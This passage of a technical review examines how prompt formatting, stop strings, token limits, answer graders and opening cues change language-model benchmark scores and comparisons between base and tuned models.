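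The paper's headline figure of up to 11% comes from one model on one of five further benchmarks, and gains of one or two points are much more typical. Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 63.3% to 75.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. The paper's text attributes this gain to a different test, HellaSwag, but its results table lists it under TruthfulQA.

The researchers also measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted each model's N answers into ten groups, B₁ to B₁₀, by the probability of the chosen letter, and calculated the expected calibration error:

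ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here acc is the share of correct answers in a group and conf is the group's average confidence. Joining the space to the letter cut the error from 7.4 to 1.7 points for Gemma 3 4B and from 2.6 to 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most other models improved too, but the error for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rose from 3.9 to 4.9 points.

Several variations on Llama 3.1 8B support the token explanation. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, accuracy was 62.21% under both methods, because the tokeniser separates a space from a digit anyway, so both prompts give the same tokens. Another variation put a space before each letter in the option list, so that the list matched " A" instead of "A". Accuracy fell slightly for the " A" method and rose slightly for the "A" method, the opposite of what should happen if matching the list were important.

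The advantage persisted with five solved examples, even though each example tokenized the space and letter the same way as the final answer. When the model reasoned before giving its letter, the advantage shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. *Mind the Gap* recommends always joining the space to the letter and comparing models only on scores obtained that way.

These changes are far smaller than the drops in Xu and colleagues' copying test, probably in large part because of the scoring method. A separate space token makes all four answer letters less probable, but the scoring compares only those four, so a drop they share doesn't change which one is chosen. When a model writes freely, it can produce some other token instead of a letter, so a trailing space should do more harm in tests with written answers.

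### Chess moves after a trailing space

Chess is a useful example because moves are written in a strict notation. A game record might begin "1. e4 e5 2.", followed by White's second move. In 2024, the blogger Dynomight asked language models to continue such records. Cook (2025) recounts in *Practical consequences of tokenization details* that open models played "much, much worse" when the prompt ended with a space after "2." than when they wrote the space themselves.

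This could happen because of how the text is split into tokens. In an ordinary game record, the space before "e4" is part of the same token as the "e". If the prompt ends with a space, that space becomes a separate token, so the model has to start its move with a bare letter where it has learned to predict a space and letter together. Cook gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Dynomight was asking more broadly why most language models played chess so badly. The forum post *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* describes a test of 13 models against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. Most played badly, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues plain text instead of holding a conversation, was the exception. Carlini, a casual player, had also found that this model could beat him, whereas GPT-4 couldn't finish a game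 without a few illegal moves.

Dynomight first considered four explanations: chat tuning might destroy chess ability, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct might have trained on more chess, its architecture might suit the game, or different kinds of training data might compete. A week later, Dynomight settled on the prompt format as the main explanation. Willison (2024) summarizes the revised theory in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*: a completion model naturally continues a game record with a good move, and presenting the same record as a chat message makes the moves much worse.

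Changes to the prompt brought GPT-4o, a chat model, almost to the level of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Giving it three examples of positions with valid replies helped a lot, and so did asking it to repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own. Repetition may help because the new move then directly follows a game record, as it would in training text. The model, rather than the prompt, also supplies the space before the new move.

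This is good evidence against the idea that chat tuning destroys chess ability, because a prompt can't restore an ability that the weights no longer have. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the chat format does, because the comparison isn't between a base model and its tuned version. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct are different models, and the second seems from its name to have had some instruction tuning too.

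The paper *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports training the same starting model, GPT-3.5-turbo, on chess in two formats. One gave the earlier moves in a single block, and the other split them between alternating user and assistant messages. The model played much better with the single block, although both formats contained the same moves. Format can evidently matter even after training on the task, and even when the difference is not a trailing space.

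Training text probably matters as well. Willison cites an OpenAI paper that says GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in standard notation, all by players rated 1800 or higher. He also wrote at the time that no model from another company had shown any talent for chess. If so, leaving out the trailing space improved the open models' play, but they were still bad at chess.

### The character between worked examples

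Another effect of a single character looks similar but has a different cause. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma and a number sign, and kept the examples and questions the same. These are the best and worst MMLU scores:

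| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-instruct | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-instruct | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-instruct | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-instruct | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |

The "±23%" in the paper's abstract is the difference between the best and worst separators, though the "±" could suggest a rise or fall of 23 points from a normal score. Typical differences are smaller, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points across the 30 separators for each model. On ARC-Challenge, the best and worst separators were only 2 to 10 points apart.

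This is a formatting effect, because the separator comes between examples, well before the response begins. Su and colleagues put the examples and the question in the user's turn of a chat template, so every prompt ended with the same special tokens. A different separator may change how the tokeniser splits the text around it, but it can't make the prompt end partway through a token.

Two further results suggest that the separator affects how well a model uses the examples. Adding a line that named the separator raised Qwen2.5-7B-instruct's average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B-instruct's only from 39.8% to 42.7%. Naming the separator would not repair a split token at the end of the prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B-instruct had to look up an entry in a list, its attention to the correct entry was 25% higher with line breaks between the entries than with spaces.

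All the open models in the study were instruction-tuned, so the size of the effect in base models is unknown. The scores are also low for these models. Llama-3.1-8B-instruct reached 52.0% with its best separator, whereas *Mind the Gap* measured 68.7% for the same model with no examples. Su and colleagues chose a simple, uniform procedure rather than one that would maximize each model's score, and some of the variation may come from that procedure.

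## Whether the answer ends and whether the grader finds it

A prompt suffix can change a benchmark score even when every solution stays the same. A written response counts as correct only if the model states its result before the token limit and the grader finds that result. For example, a suffix that asks for a boxed answer may raise the score just by getting the model to write its answer in a format the grader can find.

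### Splitting the score in two

Let E be the share of responses in which the grader finds an answer, and let A be the accuracy among those responses. Since a missing answer counts as wrong,

Score = E × A

Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems, and the grader is equally likely to find right and wrong answers. The score is 48% if the grader finds 60% of the answers (0.60 × 0.80) and 76% if it finds 95%. The model solves the same problems in both cases, but the 28-point difference looks like a large gain in mathematical ability.

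The independence assumption matters because the score depends on which answers the grader misses. Suppose 80% of the answers are correct and the grader finds 60% of all answers. If the missing answers are all correct, the score is 40%. If they include all the wrong ones, the score is 60%. Better extraction also doesn't always raise the score much. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% under the RL-Zero template, with 94% of its answers missing. If the missing answers were correct at the same rate as the others, a perfect grader would have raised the score to only about 8%.

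### Models that keep writing

In a textbook or a list of exercises, the text after a solution is often another problem, so a base model that has finished its answer may write a new question and answer that too. It may also repeat itself until it reaches the token limit. Evaluators usually deal with this by choosing a stop string, which ends the response as soon as the model writes it.

Li (2025) measured the effect of removing the stop string. The prompt had one solved problem and then the test question, labelled "Question:" and "Answer:", and the stop string was a blank line followed by "Question:". Without it, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 76.6% to 63.8% because the model went on to other problems. A stop string can't affect the text before it, so apart from sampling noise, the whole 12.8-point loss came from what the model wrote afterwards. The grader probably took the last answer in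 the response, which now belonged to a different problem. In that case, E would stay high and the loss would show up in A, where it would look like mathematical errors.

Li also tried making the model begin with "To", or with "Question:" and a repetition of the problem, and found that such simple prompts work surprisingly well but not universally. With the second prompt, a stop string of "Question:" without the blank line would end the response at its first word.

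A stop string can also cut off the answer. The released code for RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test, stops generation at the first line break. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6 writes a line break in its reasoning before answering, so its responses came out empty and it scored 0.0%. Without the stop string, it scored 85.9% on the same questions with the same grader. The same stop string would end about 85% of Olmo-3-7B's uncued responses under the RL-Zero template at the first token, because that token contains a line break.

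The token limit can have an equally large effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a tuned model, on GSM8K with several limits and changed nothing else.

| Token limit | Responses that reached the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A response can reach the token limit and still contain the right answer. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses ended on their own, but 51.55% were correct, so at least 10.7% must have stated the right answer and then continued to the limit. This should be more common in base models, which usually haven't been trained to stop after answering.

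Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of Qwen3-8B's 1,319 final answers and added about 1% to the average length, since the model had usually finished long before the original limit. A base model that never stops would use all the extra tokens. In *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), nearly all responses from the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens, and Lyu's grader could parse too few of them for a comparison with the model's reinforcement-trained versions.

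### Graders that expect one form of answer

Verma also saved one set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K responses and graded it with three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after "####", the marker that GSM8K's own solutions use, gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. The looser rule found answers, but often the wrong ones, so a low missing-answer rate doesn't guarantee a good grader.

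On multiple-choice questions, a base model may give its choice in a sentence. In Lyu's example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered a question about average speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A grader that accepts only boxed answers marks this wrong. OpenAI's simple-evals grader instead looks for a line beginning with "Answer:". In most of the comparisons where Lyu could read both models' answers, it gave the reinforcement-trained model exactly 0% because that model had boxed its answers.

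Even after finding the answer, a grader may not recognise it as equivalent to the reference. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rule-based mathematics graders are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct ones. The acceptance rate also depends on the settings, with four configurations accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested the Qwen-Math grader on responses from a tuned reasoning model and found that it accepted 95% of correct answers on one collection of problems and 86% on another. These mistakes usually lower scores, and they lower them more when a prompt leads the model to write its results in unusual notation.

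### Asking Qwen3 for "Answer:"

Sang, Xu and colleagues, in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, investigated why their Qwen3 scores on MATH-500 were 20 to over 40 points below the published ones. Their prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", in almost the same words as the RL-Zero template, and their grader looked only for that line. They compared this with two other prompts, one that asked for a boxed answer and one that didn't specify a format. For both of these, the grader looked for a boxed answer.

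The checkpoints described as base models were almost certainly tuned. They ran in non-thinking mode, which Alibaba added by fine-tuning after pretraining. The published scores that the tests were meant to reproduce also match those for tuned models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The results therefore show how a learned answer format can conflict with a grader, but not how large the effect is in Qwen3's base models.

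The first three columns of scores are for MATH-500. The last column covers MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 together, and gives the share of all responses with a correct boxed answer that the "Answer:" grader missed.

| Model | Box requested | No format requested | "Answer:" requested | Correct boxes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.0% | 78.9% | 39.1% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 78.7% | 60.4% | 9.5% |
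| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 82.3% | 52.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 80.8% | 52.8% | 2.7% |

The models scored nearly as well when the prompt didn't specify an answer format as when it asked for a boxed answer, which suggests that they box their answers by default. They scored 20 to 42 points lower when the prompt asked for "Answer:" than when it asked for a box.

Missed boxes explain only part of this loss. Across the three tests, weighted by number of problems, scores fell by about 39 points for the 4B model, 19 for the 8B, 29 for the 14B and 28 for the 32B. Missed boxes account for about half of the loss for the 4B and 8B models, but only 14% for the 14B model and 10% for the 32B model (the last column divided by the total loss). A grader that uses the last box when it finds no "Answer:" line, as Wang and colleagues' does, would have recovered those points.

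Sang and colleagues think the "Answer:" instruction also makes the models reason worse. That is plausible, but the graders also differ in how they compare answers. The one for boxed answers checks whether the answer is equivalent to the reference, while the one for "Answer:" requires an exact match, so it may reject a correct fraction or formula written differently. Differences in notation can hardly explain the losses on AIME, where every answer is a whole number. Qwen3-32B still fell from 20.8% to 5.6% on AIME 2025, so something else probably lowered the scores too.

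### BOSE, an evaluation method for base models

Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, designed an evaluation method to address both stopping and answer format in base models. For written answers, the prompt gives several solved problems and then the new one. Each problem follows the label "Problem:", and each solution starts with "Let's think step by step" and ends with a boxed answer. The researchers call this a light instruction because the prompt has no separate list of demands. "Problem:" is also the stop string, so the response ends if the model starts to write another problem.

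They compared this prompt with an ordinary instruction to act as an expert, reason step by step and box the answer. These are average scores for base models on five mathematics tests and one logic test:

| Base model | Ordinary instruction | Ordinary instruction with examples | Light instruction without examples | Light instruction with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 12.1% | 15.8% | 36.9% |
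| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5% | 12.9% | 25.6% | 49.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% | 35.6% | 48.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 60.5% |

The full method gave the best average for every model, though it added only two points for Qwen2.5-72B. Under the light instruction without examples, four of the six models scored exactly zero on Minerva Math. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 29% with examples, so some of the low scores must come from format or stopping. Luan and colleagues didn't test the stop string separately, so its share of the gain is unknown.

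For multiple-choice tests, BOSE uses a form of cloze scoring that compares perplexities. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model, and the option with the lowest perplexity is taken as its answer. A model can be tested this way early in pretraining, before it has learned what the letters A to D mean in a test.

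The researchers judged the method partly by whether scores rise steadily during pretraining. They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation. For n checkpoints, of which P pairs have the same order by score as by training time,

τ = 4P / (n(n − 1)) − 1

which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order. On three multiple-choice tests, τ rose on average from 0.59 to 0.84 for a one-billion-parameter model and from 0.78 to 0.87 for a two-billion-parameter one. The improvement was smaller on the written tests, from 0.34 to 0.41 and from 0.46 to 0.54, and on Minerva Math the scores became less steady.

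They also checked whether base models rank in the same order as their chat-tuned versions. Across six Llama models, the average τ on the written tests rose from 0.41 to 0.78. On CMath, a Chinese school mathematics test, 14 of the 15 pairs of models ranked the same way before and after tuning, up from 11. The models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so many pairs should be easy to rank. On 16 checkpoints from the researchers' own pretraining, τ rose only from 0.07 to 0.26, so a base model's score was still a poor guide to which checkpoint would do best after tuning.

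### Checking whether the reasoning changed

Four checks help separate a change in stopping or extraction from a change in reasoning. The easiest is to report the missing-answer rate for each prompt. If a suffix only helps the grader find more answers, the score can't rise by more than the missing-answer rate falls. For example, if the rate falls from 40% to 5%, finding more answers can add at most 35 points, so a larger gain must have another cause. A smaller gain could come from either kind of change.

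The second check is the share of responses that reach the token limit. If that share is high, the evaluator should raise the limit and see whether the score changes. If the score stays the same, the model may be repeating itself or answering questions it made up, and the text just before the limit should show which.

A third check is to regrade the saved responses with a different grader. Luan and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-4o to judge each response against the reference answer regardless of the response's format.

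| Test | Ordinary instruction, original grader | Ordinary instruction, GPT-4o | BOSE, original grader | BOSE, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMath | 20.6% | 22.7% | 53.5% | 53.9% |
| Gaokao2023EN | 1.0% | 4.9% | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| CollegeMath | 2.9% | 9.9% | 18.9% | 24.4% |

On two of the tests, the original grader missed most of the correct answers given under the ordinary instruction. But with GPT-4o as the grader, the gain was still 87% to 95% of what the original grader had reported, so most of the improvement came from what the model wrote.

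*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found a much larger effect of regrading. On ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between models' scores under different prompts rose from 0.30 with rule-based grading to 0.92 when a language model graded the answers. The paper concludes that the prompt sensitivity found in earlier work comes largely from rigid grading. That may be true of the tests it covers, but the BOSE results are a clear exception.

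A language model can also make mistakes as a grader, so the last check is for a person to read a sample of the failures. Some will contain a correct answer that the grader missed because of its form or because another problem followed it. Others will be unfinished, and a longer output limit may show whether the model reaches the correct answer. The remaining failures are wrong solutions, which are the best evidence of a real difference in reasoning. Olmo-3-7B's five-token answer to the question about music students is one of these, because no change of grader would make it correct.

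## What format does to comparisons between base and tuned models

A tuned model usually scores higher than the base model it came from, but part of that gain can come from a change in how its responses begin. Let p_B(c | x) be the base model's probability of beginning with c, and Acc_B(x, c) its accuracy after c. Let p_T and Acc_T be the same quantities for the tuned model. Subtracting one model's accuracy formula from the other's gives

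Acc_T(x) − Acc_B(x) = Σ_c [p_T(c | x) − p_B(c | x)] Acc_B(x, c) + Σ_c p_T(c | x) [Acc_T(x, c) − Acc_B(x, c)]

The first sum is the gain from choosing better openings. The second is the gain from continuing better after the same opening.

The swap of openings described earlier measures both sums for Olmo-3-7B and its reinforcement-trained version. The first sum is 36.0 points, the base model's gain on MATH-500 when it continued the trained model's openings. The second is −2.6 points, because the trained model scored lower than the base model after the same openings. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this small difference may be chance.

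The reverse swap, in which the trained model continued the base model's openings and scored 43.7%, is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues defined the opening as everything up to the first blank line plus two more tokens. A base-model opening could therefore contain a finished wrong answer, and the trained model may have stopped there.

### Reinforcement learning and the probability of the cue

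To see how training changes openings, Wang and colleagues ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on several base models, using the 7,500 MATH training problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 problems and received a reward R of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The update depends on how each response compares with the other responses to the same problem:

Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/16) Σⱼ Rⱼ

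A positive Â makes every token in the response more probable, including the first. For Olmo-3-7B, the average Â is about +0.30 for responses that open with a blank line and −0.17 for those that open with a single line break. These averages are the model's accuracy after each opening minus its overall uncued accuracy, both given earlier. Training should therefore favour the blank line even if the model learns nothing else.

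Training raised the probability that Olmo-3-7B began with a blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65, and the probability that Qwen3-14B began with "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58. Training doesn't always make the exact cue that the search selected much more likely. In Qwen3-4B, the probability of "To determine" rose only from 0.02 to 0.08, while the combined probability of all openings starting with "To" rose from 0.20 to 0.58.

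The researchers also compared the base and trained models at every position in a response. They gave both models the same preceding text and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p_T ‖ p_B) = Σ_v p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_B(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the two distributions are identical. The divergence was largest at the first two positions and small afterwards, regardless of which model generated the text.

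This pattern alone doesn't show that the later changes are unimportant. The divergence between two models over whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each position, so small differences at a thousand positions can add up to more than large ones at two. An average can also obscure a few positions where a different token decides the answer. The swap of openings is better evidence because it measures accuracy directly.

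Changes in the weights also suggest that the cue matters. Wang and colleagues split the update to one matrix in Olmo-3-7B's last layer into directions. The two largest made up 55.9% of the update's squared size, and both pushed the output towards or away from "Okay" and paragraph breaks, depending on the input.

With the cue and no training, Olmo-3-7B was about as accurate on MATH-500 as after 100 training steps, and Qwen3-14B about as accurate as after 50. One hundred steps take 51,200 sampled responses with graded answers, whereas the cue search takes 9,600 responses and no answer key. Further training with the cue in place added little for these two models. It did help Qwen3-4B, which reached the same accuracy in 100 steps with its cue as in 300 steps without it. These runs were short, used one set of problems, and limited responses to 4,096 tokens, so longer training on harder problems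 could well add more.

### What remains after both models get a cue

The cue recovers less of the gain on harder tests. The next table compares Olmo-3-7B with the reinforcement-trained version that the Allen Institute released, both under the RL-Zero template.

| Benchmark | Base, no cue | Base, with cue | Trained, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
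| AMC 23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |

The cue raises the base model's score by more than training does on GSM8K, MATH-500 and HumanEval. On AMC 23 it gives about 80% of the gain from training, and on AIME 2024 only about half. A reader who saw only the MATH-500 row would conclude that training had added nothing beyond the opening.

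On every mathematics benchmark, the cued Qwen3-14B base model scored either higher than the trained model or less than a point below it. The trained model came from the 300-step run, so it may have had less training than the Allen Institute's model. On code, however, the cue lowered the base model's score from 86.3% to 82.6%, while training raised it to 88.7%.

Giving both models the cue removes the difference in openings more directly. Each gap in the table below is the trained model's MATH-500 score minus the base model's, in percentage points.

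| Model | Template | Gap with no cue | Gap with the cue for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | RL-Zero (used in training) | 32.8 | −2.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Boxed | 17.6 | 3.9 |
| Olmo-3-32B | RL-Zero (used in training) | 19.9 | 4.6 |
| Olmo-3-32B | Boxed | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Boxed (used in training) | 20.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Zero | 15.0 | 4.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | RL-Zero | 43.4 | 11.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Boxed | 33.5 | 19.1 |

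For the Olmo and Qwen models, most of the gap between the base and tuned versions disappears when both get the cue. SmolLM3-3B still has a gap of 12 to 19 points, so training must have improved more than the model's first two tokens. The cue used for SmolLM3-3B may also not be the best one.

The table also shows that a trained model's advantage depends on the template. Training makes good openings likely after the template used in training, but this effect carries over only partly to other templates. Qwen3-14B gained about 15 points under the boxed template it was trained with, but only three under the RL-Zero template, from 55.3% to 58.3%. On GSM8K, the trained Olmo-3-7B scored only 6.3% under the boxed template, which was unfamiliar to it, and 71.7% when the cue was added. Using the same template for both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because one of them may have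 been trained on it.

### Training only the first 32 tokens

Another way to measure the effect of openings is to train nothing else. Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization*, did this with a method called Prefix-RL:

1. A small model of about a billion parameters reads the question and writes the first 32 tokens of the answer.
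2. A larger model, whose weights never change, writes the rest.
3. A program checks the final answer, and reinforcement learning updates only the small model.

The table gives scores for two of the larger models. The Llama model stores its weights at reduced precision.

| Benchmark | Qwen-7B alone | Qwen-7B with Prefix-RL | Llama-70B alone | Llama-70B with Prefix-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67.4% | 74.4% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
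| AIME | 23.0% | 25.8% | 32.8% | 49.1% |
| AMC 23 | 40.3% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 46.2% |
| Minerva Math | 19.1% | 22.4% | 29.0% | 34.6% |

Openings of 8 to 32 tokens improved all the benchmarks. The researchers estimate that training takes about 3,000 times less computation than ordinary reinforcement learning on a model of that size, because the large model only generates text.

The results support the cautious conclusion in the paper's abstract that "at least some of the gains from RL" come from favouring a better solution strategy. They don't show how much of the gains this explains, because the table has no scores for the same large models after full reinforcement learning. A general shift towards better openings also doesn't obviously explain why Llama-70B improved by 16.3 points on AIME but only 1.2 on AMC 23.

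Thirty-two tokens can also hold much more than a cue. Unlike "Okay", which is the same for every problem, the small model's opening depends on the question and could name a method, set up an equation or give the first step of the solution. Some of the improvement may therefore come from mathematics that the small model learned. The researchers also tested a simpler method that groups existing openings and selects the best one. Its results are a better guide to the effect of format alone, because a fixed opening contains no help specific to the problem.

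A related method trains the whole model, but only on the openings of its own responses. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) reports that training this way on as few as eight tokens per response improved reasoning about as much as training on full responses selected for correct answers. The method is based on the idea that a model's different attempts at a problem tend to begin with similar steps. The result again suggests that much of the benefit of some tuning methods comes from the first few words.

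### Audits of published gains

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked whether seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning reported inflated gains because they had tested the base model poorly. In most of them, the model's score before reinforcement learning was well below official or standardised figures. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model does when tested properly. The causes included answer formats, weak answer extraction and poor sampling settings.

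Their example from *Spurious Rewards* shows how much the starting score can matter. Four papers give these MATH-500 scores for the same untrained model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Paper | Untrained score |
|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards* | 49.4% |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.6% |
| *A Sober Look* | 64.3% |
| *Absolute Zero* | 64.8% |

If the starting score in *Spurious Rewards* were 64.3%, the gain from correct rewards would fall from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards would fall from 21.4 points to 6.5.

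A reader of the audit reasonably objected that a better test might add the same 15 points to the trained model, leaving the gain unchanged, so both models need to be retested under one procedure. The reader also thought 49% was believable, because Alibaba had reported only 55.4% for the model. The auditors replied that Alibaba's figure was for the full MATH test, not the 500-problem subset. They agreed that retesting both models would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights were not public. The reader then concluded that the papers give too little evidence for their conclusions, which is a weaker claim than that the conclusions are wrong.

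Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, did retest models whose weights were public. They used the same software for all of them, tuned the sampling settings for each model, and averaged three runs on MATH-500 and ten on AIME. These are their results for models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
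|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

The three models in the middle rows were trained with reinforcement learning, and all gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. The paper's abstract describes the gains from reinforcement learning as modest and far below earlier claims. That description fits the paper's results for models that had already learned to write long reasoning before reinforcement learning, most of which did not improve significantly. It understates the gains for base models, which the paper's text reports as substantial and statistically significant.

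The gains on AIME 2024 mostly did not carry over to AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, though leaked test questions could have the same effect. Scores on such small tests also vary a lot by chance. Across 20 runs that differed only in random seed, the standard deviation was 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on AIME 2024 and AMC 23. Running the same test on different hardware changed AIME 2024 scores by up to eight points.

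Even a standardised test can give a base model too low a score. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores about 69% with no template, and measured from that score, Oat-Zero's gain would be about 10 points instead of 15. The problem is more obvious for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 3.3% as a base model and 57.5% after Alibaba's instruction tuning. Lyu found that nearly all of this base model's responses ran to the token limit, so some of that 54-point gap probably arises because the model didn't stop.

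### Base and instruction-tuned models on mathematics

Unequal testing can also favour the base model. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 20 responses was correct. These are some of the GSM8K results:

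| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% | 67.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models do better without examples and that instruction-tuned models rely on particular prompt patterns. However, they tested the two kinds of model very differently. For a base model, the program took the 20 most probable first tokens and generated one response from each. The model passed if any of the 20 responses reached the right answer, which removes most of the penalty for usually choosing a bad first token.

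The tuned models sampled 20 responses at a temperature of 0.05. That temperature raises each token's probability to the 20th power before rescaling, so a token that is 1.5 times as likely as another becomes about 3,300 times as likely. The 20 responses would be nearly identical, and little better than a single attempt.

The grading differed too. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into a structured data format called JSON, while another language model extracted the base models' answers from ordinary text. Something in this set-up must have caused many of the tuned models' correct answers to be missed, because Verma measured about 93% for the tuned Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with one response per problem, compared with 67.9% in this study with 20 responses per problem.

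The results are therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning harms mathematical ability, and better evidence that the test itself can produce a large gap. With eight examples added, Qwen3-14B went from a 31-point lead for the base model to a one-point lead for the tuned model. On MATH-500, changing the grader reduced the same model's gap from 10.8 points to 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison depends on the grader, and they left for later work a comparison that uses the same sampling method for both kinds of model.

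They also report that base models usually did better on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. In those results, the base versions of Llama3-3B and SmolLM-3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories. This is very unlikely for two different models and may be a copying error.

### Whether base models are more sensitive to format

The cue experiments suggest that base models are more sensitive, but the answer depends on what changes in the prompt. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that measures how much a model's probabilities change when a prompt keeps its meaning but changes its form. Take N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, and let y_j be the model's response to x_j, with L_j tokens. The sensitivity for that set of prompts is

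ψ = [1 / N(N − 1)] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / L_j) |log [P(y_j | xᵢ) / P(y_j | x_j)]|

Each term measures how much the probability of the response to one version changes when it follows another version. Dividing by L_j makes long and short responses comparable. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the prompt sets in a test. A value of zero means rewording the prompt never changes the probabilities. With natural logarithms, a value of 1.1 means the average token becomes about three times more or less probable.

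Chatterjee and colleagues tested four pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU and on Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests. For each prompt, they wrote 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrases. The table gives POSIX values for the changes that had the largest effect on each test.

| Model | Templates on MMLU, base | Templates on MMLU, tuned | Paraphrases on Alpaca, base | Paraphrases on Alpaca, tuned |
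|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.22 | 1.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.67 | 1.50 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

Across both tests, the tuned model was less sensitive to templates in six of the eight comparisons, with one tie, but more sensitive to paraphrases in seven of eight. Adding a single solved example made most models much less sensitive. The Mistral base model's sensitivity to templates fell from 1.22 to 0.20, while its tuned version's fell only from 1.46 to 1.39.

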